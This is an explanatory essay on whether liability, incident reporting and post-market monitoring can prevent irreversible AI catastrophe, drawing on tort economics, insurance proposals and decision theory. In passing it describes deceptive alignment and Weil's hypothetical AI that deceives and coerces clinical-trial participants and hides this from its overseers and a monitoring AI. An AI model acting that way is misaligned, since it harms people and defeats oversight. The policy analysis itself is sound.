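# Whether reactive governance tools come too late for irreversible AI catastrophe

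## What reactive governance tools are and why they are said to come too late

Reactive, or *ex post*, governance tools are rules triggered by an event that has already happened, such as an injury, an accident or a dangerous malfunction. Proposals for governing artificial intelligence rely mostly on three of them: liability, incident reporting and post-market monitoring. A company must satisfy preventive, or *ex ante*, rules, such as licensing and safety-testing requirements, before it starts or continues an activity.

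Legislators usually combine preventive and reactive tools. The EU AI Act sets conditions in advance for systems it classes as high-risk, and requires their providers to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes such duties as part of the "dominant blueprint" for detecting and remedying AI harms. Critics argue that rules that apply only after harm occurs are useless if the first harm is an irreversible catastrophe. Defenders answer that companies behave differently when they know such rules exist, and that reports of small failures can help people anticipate large ones.

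### Three tools and an ordinary example of each

Liability is a duty to pay for harm. Suppose a car's brakes fail and the injured driver sues the manufacturer. Under negligence, the driver must prove that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the driver needs to show only that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, even if the manufacturer was careful. The difference can be smaller in practice. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, explains that in many US states a clear malfunction is enough evidence of a defect to put the case before a jury. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a "product" subject to strict liability, so ordinary negligence is the only form of liability that plainly applies to AI developers in the United States today.

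Incident reporting is a duty or practice of telling an authority about harmful or dangerous events within a set time. For example, two airliners might pass closer together than the rules allow without anyone being hurt. The crews report it, investigators work out how it happened, and other airlines and control towers change their procedures. Lawyers and safety engineers call an event that could have caused serious harm but did not a near miss. The International Civil Aviation Organization's rules require near misses to be investigated and forbid using the investigation to assign blame. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents these rules as a precedent for AI.

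Post-market monitoring means watching a product in use for harms that testing missed. Testing can miss a drug's rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000 and the maker tests the drug on 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that none of them will have it. Once a million people take the drug, about a hundred will. A regulator that collects doctors' reports can then see the pattern and add a warning or withdraw the drug.

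The car, the aircraft and the drug also had to meet preventive requirements, which were safety standards for the car, an airworthiness certificate for the aircraft and clinical trials for the drug. Many of the preventive proposals for AI rely on controlling computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) outlines several, including physical limits on how many chips can work together and requirements that several parties consent before a risky training run begins. Regulators can also use compute to determine who has to comply with a rule. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties, if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic.

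### The case for a robust core

That threshold suits an industry in which capability comes from ever larger training runs, but some capability now comes from computation at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that reasons at length, or samples many answers, each time someone uses it. The two models would have the same capability, but the first would be ten times over the European threshold and the second ten times under it. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) extends the argument to neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain. These chips compute in sparse electrical spikes, so a count of floating-point operations hardly describes them. Their internal connections also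 keep changing during use, so an auditor has no fixed model to certify. Unlike reasoning at the time of use, these chips are still a marginal case, and Sastry and colleagues expected them to be useful mainly for running models, not for training them.

Someone injured by an AI system can sue regardless of the hardware it ran on. Tort law, which governs such suits, covers a new technology even before a legislature has passed a statute about it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence in particular because the duty to take reasonable care is broad enough to cover a model that a company uses only internally, or stores so carelessly that thieves copy it. Similarly, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a reporting system can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to specify beforehand which harms to look for. Advantages like these motivate the idea of a robust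 core, a small set of rules (usually liability, reporting and monitoring) meant to work whatever technical form AI takes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend some of the same tools for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that experts will not soon agree on how dangerous AI is, so policymakers should prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong. They include early warning systems and adverse event reporting among these measures. They think preventive approaches suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, agrees that some harms appear only in real use and could not have been reliably anticipated by prior assessment. In the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary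 Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add an argument from liberty. They say a restriction based on anticipated harm needs a stronger justification than one based on demonstrated harm, since the anticipated harm may never occur.

Technical change is a weaker argument for waiting until harm occurs than it looks, because preventive rules can also be independent of architecture. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever models they build. An audit duty of that kind would survive a change of hardware as well as negligence law does. The general advice in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) is to aim rules at what AI systems do and its effects, and a licensing scheme could follow that advice. Technical change is therefore a reason to write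 rules about conduct and consequences, but not a reason to wait for harm. A better argument for waiting is that regulators do not know in advance what to forbid.

A rule that works for any kind of machine may still fail when the harm is very large. Sastry and colleagues observe that policymakers have often preferred to impose costs after harm occurs, but they note an exception for harm so large that no actor could compensate for it. They write that catastrophic risks are often of this kind.

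### The objection

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), is the classic statement of the objection and predates today's AI industry. It sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, everybody) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal because they would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of the paper's examples is a badly programmed superintelligence.

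Bostrom argues that people learned to handle every other kind of danger by living through it. Road accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal have happened many times, and societies adjusted after each. An existential catastrophe would leave either no survivors or none with the means to adjust. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," he wrote, and he called the reactive approach "unworkable". He called instead for foresight and a willingness to take preventive action and accept its moral and economic burdens.

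An irreversible catastrophe is a harm so large and lasting that nobody could repair it, compensate for it or correct course afterwards. The term is slightly wider than extinction, because permanent loss of control over AI systems would qualify even if most people survived. Gomez and colleagues propose checking in turn whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society. In an irreversible catastrophe society does not recover, but smaller events can be partly irreversible. If criminals copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), for example, nobody can recall the copies, so containment has failed, though society may carry on much as before.

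Applied to AI, the objection has three premises:

1. The worst outcome of AI development could not be undone.
2. Liability, incident reporting and post-market monitoring take effect only after harm has occurred.
3. No smaller harm will lead to a correction beforehand. Either none will come, or it will come too late, or people will not heed it.

If all three are true, reactive tools cannot prevent the worst outcome, so avoiding it depends on preventive rules.

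Few people dispute premise 1 as worded. Critics instead dispute how likely the catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously pursues goals that its makers did not intend, a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They question whether the catastrophe will happen, which leaves open what anyone could do afterwards.

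The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Bostrom himself qualified. In a footnote, he allowed that some existential risks have milder versions to learn from. Small meteors, for example, help scientists estimate the odds of a large one. But he thought most of the serious risks have no precedent. Much of the later debate is about which group AI belongs to.

### Two replies

According to the deterrence reply, premise 2 is mistaken because a rule can influence people before it is triggered. Police send out a speeding fine after the offence, but drivers slow down before they reach the camera. Similarly, a developer that expects to pay for the harm its models do has a reason to test them longer or release them later, years before any court hears a case. Deterrence of this kind doesn't require a warning, so if the reply is right, the objection fails even if premise 3 is true. Whether deterrence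 works for a harm far beyond what the developer could pay is a question for the economics of deterrence.

The warning reply is an objection to premise 3. It relies on the idea of a warning shot, a limited AI failure or harm that reveals a much larger danger while there is still time to act. A near miss is not necessarily a warning shot. Gomez and colleagues examined an incident in which a database belonging to a platform for AI agents was exposed. The harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but exploitation of the flaw could have raised it to 4 or 5, so this was a near miss. To count as a warning shot, it would also have to reveal something about a much larger danger. A warning shot, unlike a near miss, may do real damage.

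Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a reason to expect small failures first, which is that organisations hand consequential work to a system only after it has proved reliable at less critical work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws on the way, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it real power. The standard objection is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well through testing and early use and turns harmful only when it has enough power to succeed. Such a system might produce no revealing small failures. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and they point out that researchers have already observed some of it in leading models. These cases give some support to the argument that small failures will provide warning,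 since each detected deception is itself a warning, but they are little evidence about deception that goes undetected.

Even when a failure gives a clear warning, someone must notice and report it, an authority must understand what it means, and someone with the power to act must do so in time. If any of these steps fails, premise 3 holds.

The two replies also conflict. A developer that may have to pay for harm has a reason not to look for it or disclose it, and Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for AI because society depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. Aviation's no-blame rule is one answer. India's guidelines do something similar, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), by letting people report to the national AI incident database without threat of penalty. In 2024 Ramakrishnan recommended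 building on tort law, reasoning that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and concluded that liability and penalties could not remain the main strategy.

### Duties that begin before the harm

Premise 2 is also weak because a reporting duty can begin with a dangerous event that has hurt nobody, whereas a lawsuit for damages normally needs an injury. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want the same duty for AI when a model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone steals a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of a system. They think such an early trigger is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both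 the path to the harm and the harm itself. According to the same survey of twenty jurisdictions, South Korea's guidance for financial firms goes further and requires a report when there is concern that an incident may occur.

Duties like these are only partly reactive, because most require that something has already happened but not that it has caused harm. They are still rare in AI law. Comparing the EU AI Act with SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, Gomez and colleagues found one trigger that works without confirmed harm, a clause in SB 53 about models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. Premise 2 therefore describes current statutes better than those legislators could write. However, an early report does not stop anything by itself, and changing the trigger would not extend post-market monitoring to models that have not been released. Sastry and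 colleagues warn that a model used only inside the company that built it can also pose large risks, perhaps larger ones, since it may have easier access to private code and to its own weights.

### What kind of evidence bears on which premise

Nobody can test premise 1 by observation, but decision theory can show what follows from it, in particular when it is rational to wait for more evidence before taking an irreversible step. Economic theory about whether expected penalties change behaviour in time bears on premise 2, as does the wording of reporting laws. The evidence on premise 3 includes psychological experiments on whether people act on ambiguous signs of danger, researchers' forecasts, and the response to the AI incidents of 2026. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiments to argue that there will be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI. The history of aviation, medicine and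 other hazardous industries bears on both premises 2 and 3, but it is limited as evidence because all of those industries survived their worst accidents.

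## Whether liability can deter a harm too large to pay for

The economic case for liability is that it gives firms a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a factory has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would do $50 million of damage to its neighbours, and a safety system costing $200,000 a year would halve that chance. If the owner has to pay for the damage, its expected bill is $500,000 a year without the system and $250,000 with it, so it will install the system to save money, even if no regulator knows that such a system exists.

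Let *x* be what the firm spends on care, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A firm that must pay for all the harm it does bears the same cost, so it keeps spending until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. This level of spending also minimizes the cost to society. The deterrence reply is therefore sound for harms of ordinary size.

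### Where the expected bill falls short of the harm

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before one. He thought the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm in full, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability is the stronger option when firms know more than the authorities, because each firm can choose its own precautions. The case for regulation grows when firms cannot pay or victims do not sue, because firms' expected payments are then smaller than the expected harm. In the formal model of Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither tool alone produces the right level of risk.

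AI developers know much more about their models than any authority does, which favours liability. But liability deters less when victims can't tell whom to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Ramakrishnan has since pointed out that a developer can influence how traceable its models are. If it offers a model through its own servers, its logs may show who used it for an attack. If it publishes the weights, victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Fear of lawsuits can therefore push a developer towards publishing the weights, which is the more dangerous kind of release.

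Courts can in principle make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one victim in four wins a case, awarding four times the loss makes the firm's expected payment equal to the harm it causes. Raising damages adds no deterrence when the firm already cannot pay in full, because the increase would also go unpaid.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, since either would take everything they have. In the formula, *h* becomes the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. A firm in this position takes too little care, and if its assets are low enough it takes none. It also takes on activities it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in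 assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

Suppose that an AI developer owns $100 billion and that its models carry a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A cost that large is plausible, since Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so a precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save society $5 billion a year in expectation. But the developer can lose only the $100 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. The precaution would reduce that loss by $50 million a year, far less than the $1 billion the developer would spend on it.

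These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real probability, but the gap does not depend on it. The developer's saving is a hundredth of society's because its assets are a hundredth of the harm. The developer would need $2 trillion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. As the law professor Gabriel Weil observed in Noema magazine, once the harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care about any further increase.

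People who run AI companies have reasons besides liability to avoid a catastrophe, including that it might kill them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil accepted this but thought the motive too weak, because nobody gives their own death as much weight as eight billion deaths would warrant.

Shavell showed that a firm with limited assets has a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence it owes nothing if it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan applies this to AI. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in a safer way, with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way, with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt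 it. Negligence gives it a reason, because choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

But a negligence rule is not enough in the example of the $1 billion precaution. Even if taking the precaution freed the developer from all liability, it would save the developer only its expected loss of $0.1 billion, which is twice the saving under strict liability but a tenth of the precaution's cost. The same problem arises in a more detailed example from Ramakrishnan, in which a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. He writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programmes. This is right about the advanced programme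 if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because $50 million with no liability is less than the basic programme's total expected cost of $60 million ($10 million plus a 1% chance of losing $5 billion). The comprehensive programme is best for society, but if a court required it, a developer interested only in money would still choose the basic programme and risk liability, because $60 million is less than $200 million.

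Economists do not all agree that negligence is better. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses Shavell's ranking for the case where care costs money instead of effort. Shavell later explained why this matters in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005). A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care is effectively cheaper. He added that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. At a yearly risk of 0.05%, it takes about half a million dollars off the cost of a $1 billion precaution, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

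Liability can even make a firm more reckless. Suppose a developer has already done more damage than it can pay for, and the case will take years to reach judgment. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer may then "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the developer loses only what it would have lost anyway. For an AI company, the obvious gamble would be to build more powerful systems faster.

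### Weil's remedy: punitive damages for near misses

If courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, they could collect for the risk beforehand. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done vastly more. The extra damages would account for the risk of the catastrophe that did not happen. Weil calls such incidents near-miss cases, even though someone has been hurt.

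*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI meant to monitor it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $2 billion. Punitive damages would divide that $2 billion among the participants, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

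That sum is large enough only if the failure was certain to be discovered. If there was a one-in-five chance that a near miss would occur and reach court, the award would have to be five times as large for the expected payment to match the expected harm. Weil told AXRP that the liability for the catastrophe should be spread over the cases that courts can compensate, so the amount per case depends on how common those cases are.

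For the developer with $100 billion, damages for near misses must average $10 billion a year. If near misses have a 20% yearly chance, an award of $50 billion per case is enough. A precaution that halves the chance of both near misses and the catastrophe then saves the developer $5 billion a year, the same amount it saves society, so the developer will pay the $1 billion it costs. If near misses have only a 2% yearly chance, the court would need to award $500 billion per case, five times what the developer owns.

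| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed per case | Most the developer could pay | Yearly saving to the developer from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| 2% | $500 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.2% | $5 trillion | $100 billion | $0.1 billion |

At 2% the scheme still does some good. The developer would roughly break even on this precaution, though it would refuse an equally effective one that cost $2 billion. It has the full incentive only if near misses outnumber catastrophes by at least the ratio of the harm to its assets, which here is a hundred to one. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure that US agencies use, the ratio for human extinction is 800,000 to one. Weil's remedy is therefore better suited to disasters a few times larger than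 a company can pay for than to the irreversible catastrophe that Bostrom had in mind.

The calculation also assumes that a precaution against small failures works against large ones. A developer might train away the clumsy kinds of deception that get systems caught and leave the more capable kinds in place. If this cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 10% a year but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, the developer's expected damages fall by $5 billion a year, and there are half as many warnings. A court that knew this had happened could double the award to $100 billion, but that is everything the developer has, so the court could not raise the award again if the developer suppressed more near misses.

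Weil partly anticipated this when he proposed on AXRP that punitive damages should be highest where the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The clinical-trial system hid its behaviour from its monitor, so better monitoring might well have helped against both. But a court needs a theory of how the catastrophe would happen to apply this test, so risks that nobody has such a theory for would attract little or no liability.

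In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if developers and their insurers can be confident that punitive cases are very unlikely to arise, because developers would then have too little incentive to reduce the risk. He sees no strong reason to think this likely. If he is wrong, deterrence fails in the same circumstances as learning from small accidents, because both depend on small accidents happening. Deterrence was supposed to answer the objection even without warnings, but for harms beyond what a developer can pay, it does so only if the payment comes before any accident.

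### Due process, guesswork and concealment

US law currently stands in the way of such awards. Courts give punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. Due process also makes courts reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. If a near miss did $10 million of damage and the developer had to pay $50 billion, the multiple would be 5,000. Weil replies that economists have long criticised the malice requirement and that state courts or legislatures could remove it. The limit on multiples is harder to remove because it comes from the Constitution.

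Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that juries could estimate the risk well. He expects their awards to be erratic and to ignore much of what experts know, and he suspects that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research. Weil answers that any policy to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, after seeing how a particular system failed. He told AXRP that errors by juries are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

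Jury awards that are right on average give a developer the right incentive only if it can pay each award in full. Suppose the right award is $50 billion, but experts disagree so much that one jury in four awards $200 billion and the others award nothing. The average award is still $50 billion, but a developer that can pay at most $100 billion expects to pay only $25 billion. Erratic awards therefore weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm, and expert opinion about catastrophic AI risk is divided enough to produce them.

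Large awards also give developers more reason to be secretive. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from looking for harm. This is a concern even with ordinary damages, but a much greater one when admitting a single near miss could cost half the company. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harms they cause. They could also make directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company had not hired independent investigators beforehand. A bankrupt company's directors could not pay for the catastrophe either, but hiring the investigators costs little and would protect them from personal ruin. Even so, Ramakrishnan thinks such changes are unlikely to outweigh the incentive to stay ignorant.

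### Insurance, private and public

Insurance makes people pay for a risk before any accident happens. In an example from Shavell's 2005 paper, someone with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so their expected liability without insurance is $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000 and may decide that the activity isn't worth it. The cover can also make them more careful. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to the uninsured person, but it takes $500 off the premium if the insurer can see that the risk has fallen. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays the same, and the insured person takes less care than before because they have less to lose.

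Few firms in this position would choose to buy enough cover. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The proposals therefore make insurance compulsory. But liability has to come first. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a comment on the draft California report on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) said the report was wrong to suggest that insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability.

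Full insurance cover would solve the problem of the $100 billion developer. A fair premium on $10 trillion would be $10 billion a year, falling to $5 billion if the developer took the precaution and the insurer could verify it. This incentive would not depend on a near miss. But nobody sells such a policy. Weil told AXRP that existing policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. A $10 billion policy would add only $5 million a year to the $50 million that the developer already saves by taking the precaution.

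Weil would require more liability cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to provide the capital. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation. For the largest risks, the requirement would work much like a licence granted by an insurer instead of an agency, and it would amount to a ban if no insurer offered the cover. This requirement does more than the rest of his framework to address a catastrophe that comes without warning, and it is a preventive rule.

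It is uncertain whether insurers would do this job well. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers normally insist on a cap, that some scholars think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers, and that AI catastrophes may be too unprecedented to price. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs the carelessness that insurance encourages against the safety work that insurers do, and concludes that the net effect could be good for frontier AI but is unlikely to be by default. He favours a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer providing the cover, ideally a mutual, which its customers would own. Companies could not meet the mandate through "captives", which are insurers they set up for themselves. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the question.

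Oxford Law Blogs describes another proposal, "shared residual liability", under which frontier companies would jointly owe whatever one of them could not pay. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, and they understand one another's technology better than an insurer does. But five companies with $100 billion each could pay only a twentieth of a $10 trillion loss, so the $1 billion precaution would save them a combined $0.25 billion a year.

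The state can cover larger losses than any insurer, and it already backs private insurance for terrorism and nuclear accidents. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, priced according to the risk. The government would set the price by surveying experts, including the developers, and would encourage honesty with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly if most others do. Because developers have a reason to understate the risk, Trout would have independent experts heavily outnumber them, and might leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The fees would help fund safety research.

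A fee of this kind does not depend on near misses, and it remains payable even if the harm would exceed anyone's assets. In the running example it would be $10 billion a year, or $5 billion with the precaution. The fee must reflect what each developer does, however. If it depended only on computing power, a developer could lower it by training smaller models but not by making a given model safer. Trout criticises the nuclear fees for the same reason, because they depended on a plant's power output. He also admits that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, and says his scheme could instead be described as a tax. It would be worthless as insurance against extinction, because nobody could claim, but as a tax it could still change behaviour beforehand, provided the experts' estimates were roughly right.

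### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung published their article on the legal site Lawfare in May 2024, and Weil replied there. The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both think current tort law does too little to deter very large harms, and both would change it by statute. They disagree about what to rely on most to prevent such harms.

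Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a stopgap until there is proper regulation, and as a useful supplement afterwards. It can adapt to each case, and an industry would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. But it develops slowly, because cases can take years and most settle before a judgment. It also depends on developers judging their own risks sensibly. If they don't, the company that releases the most dangerous model may be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the prize. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

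Weil wants liability to be central because nobody, including regulators, knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A regulator can require established precautions, but a developer that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to invent better ones, or to wait until someone else does. This is Shavell's argument from knowledge, and it is the best argument for liability. Legislation could also set out the rules before the first case, which answers the objection that courts are slow, and compulsory insurance would involve insurers who judge the risk more cautiously than an overconfident developer. But a developer's knowledge helps only if the developer has a reason to use it, and liability doesn't provide that reason when the harm is too large for the developer to pay for, as it is here.

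Even a perfectly calibrated award may fail to deter a developer that faces competition. Suppose a precautionary delay costs society $1 billion but costs the developer $8 billion, because customers move to a rival. If the delay would save the developer $5 billion in expected damages, it will not wait, although society would gain if it did. Weil accepts that winner-take-all races may create distortions that liability does not fully capture. In his example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta responsible. Weil also acknowledges that developers could move to countries with weaker liability, and that officials in a nationalised laboratory would care little about damages.

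Weil has kept the main elements of his plan. Harvard College's (2026) notice for his February talk lists strict liability, insurance that scales with dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. In a July 2026 manuscript, he argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent, since a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In a drug case, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

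Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off, even if AI becomes somewhat safer, by making it much more expensive for them to insure against injury. This objection matters when choosing a rule for ordinary accidents, where someone is left to compensate. But to deter a catastrophe that all companies and insurers combined couldn't pay for, both strict liability and negligence need some payment or condition that takes effect before the harm.

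## When it is rational to wait for evidence about an irreversible risk

Legislators who require a payment or a safety condition before any harm occurs have to guess how large the harm would be. If they guess too high, they burden a useful industry needlessly. Waiting until they know more is sensible for most risks but dangerous when the harm cannot be undone. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, starting with whether to build on land that could not be restored afterward.

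### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a government can build a road worth $60 million through a forest. The forest will turn out to be worth either nothing or $100 million, with equal odds, and a study due in a year will show which. Building now gains $60 million and destroys a forest worth $50 million on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours building, with an expected net gain of $10 million. Waiting a year costs $5 million in lost traffic, but it lets the government build if the forest is worthless and leave it alone if it is valuable. That gives an even chance of gaining $55 million or nothing, which is worth $27.5 million on average, $17.5 million more than building now.

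*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this reasoning for the development of wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied it to a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages, as in the $10 million calculation, make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, it is $22.5 million, the amount the study adds to the $5 million that a year's delay would be worth without it.

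The argument for waiting needs both irreversibility and learning. If the government could cheaply replant the forest, it should build now and replant if that turns out to be wrong. If the study would never produce results, waiting would only lose traffic. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised but that, even with both conditions met, it fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

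For the forest, waiting for evidence means not clearing it, but in debates about AI it usually means that companies go on building while legislators hold off on rules. Arrow and Fisher's result favours delaying whichever step nobody can undo. For AI, this gives some support to early rules, since a legislature can repeal a licensing rule but nobody can recall a model's published weights. The support is limited because, as the OECD points out, a policy's costs can be irreversible too, for example when firms have to buy equipment that has no other use. If a rule delays a medical AI system, the deaths of patients it would have saved are also irreversible.

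### Collingridge's dilemma

The government in the forest example learns by waiting, but people may learn about a new technology's harm only by using it. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot yet tell what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast the harm well enough, so he advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct later.

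Nuclear power is an example of early design choices becoming entrenched. The economist Joshua Gans cites research on how military criteria drove the early choice of reactor designs, at the expense of designs that might have been safer or more efficient. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he proposes public funding for AI architectures that the market neglects, so that a regulator who discovers a problem has an alternative. AI already shows some of this entrenchment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the services that rely on the model.

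### Two models of AI adoption

Whether people can learn about AI's harms without using it widely turns out to decide much of the formal argument about how fast to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that they can. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, a disaster damages the sectors that are using it, and some of them cannot switch back. A planner who wants the best outcome for society should adopt the technology in a sector only when

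yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and the loss includes all future damage. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so the planner adopts the technology slowly at first and faster later.

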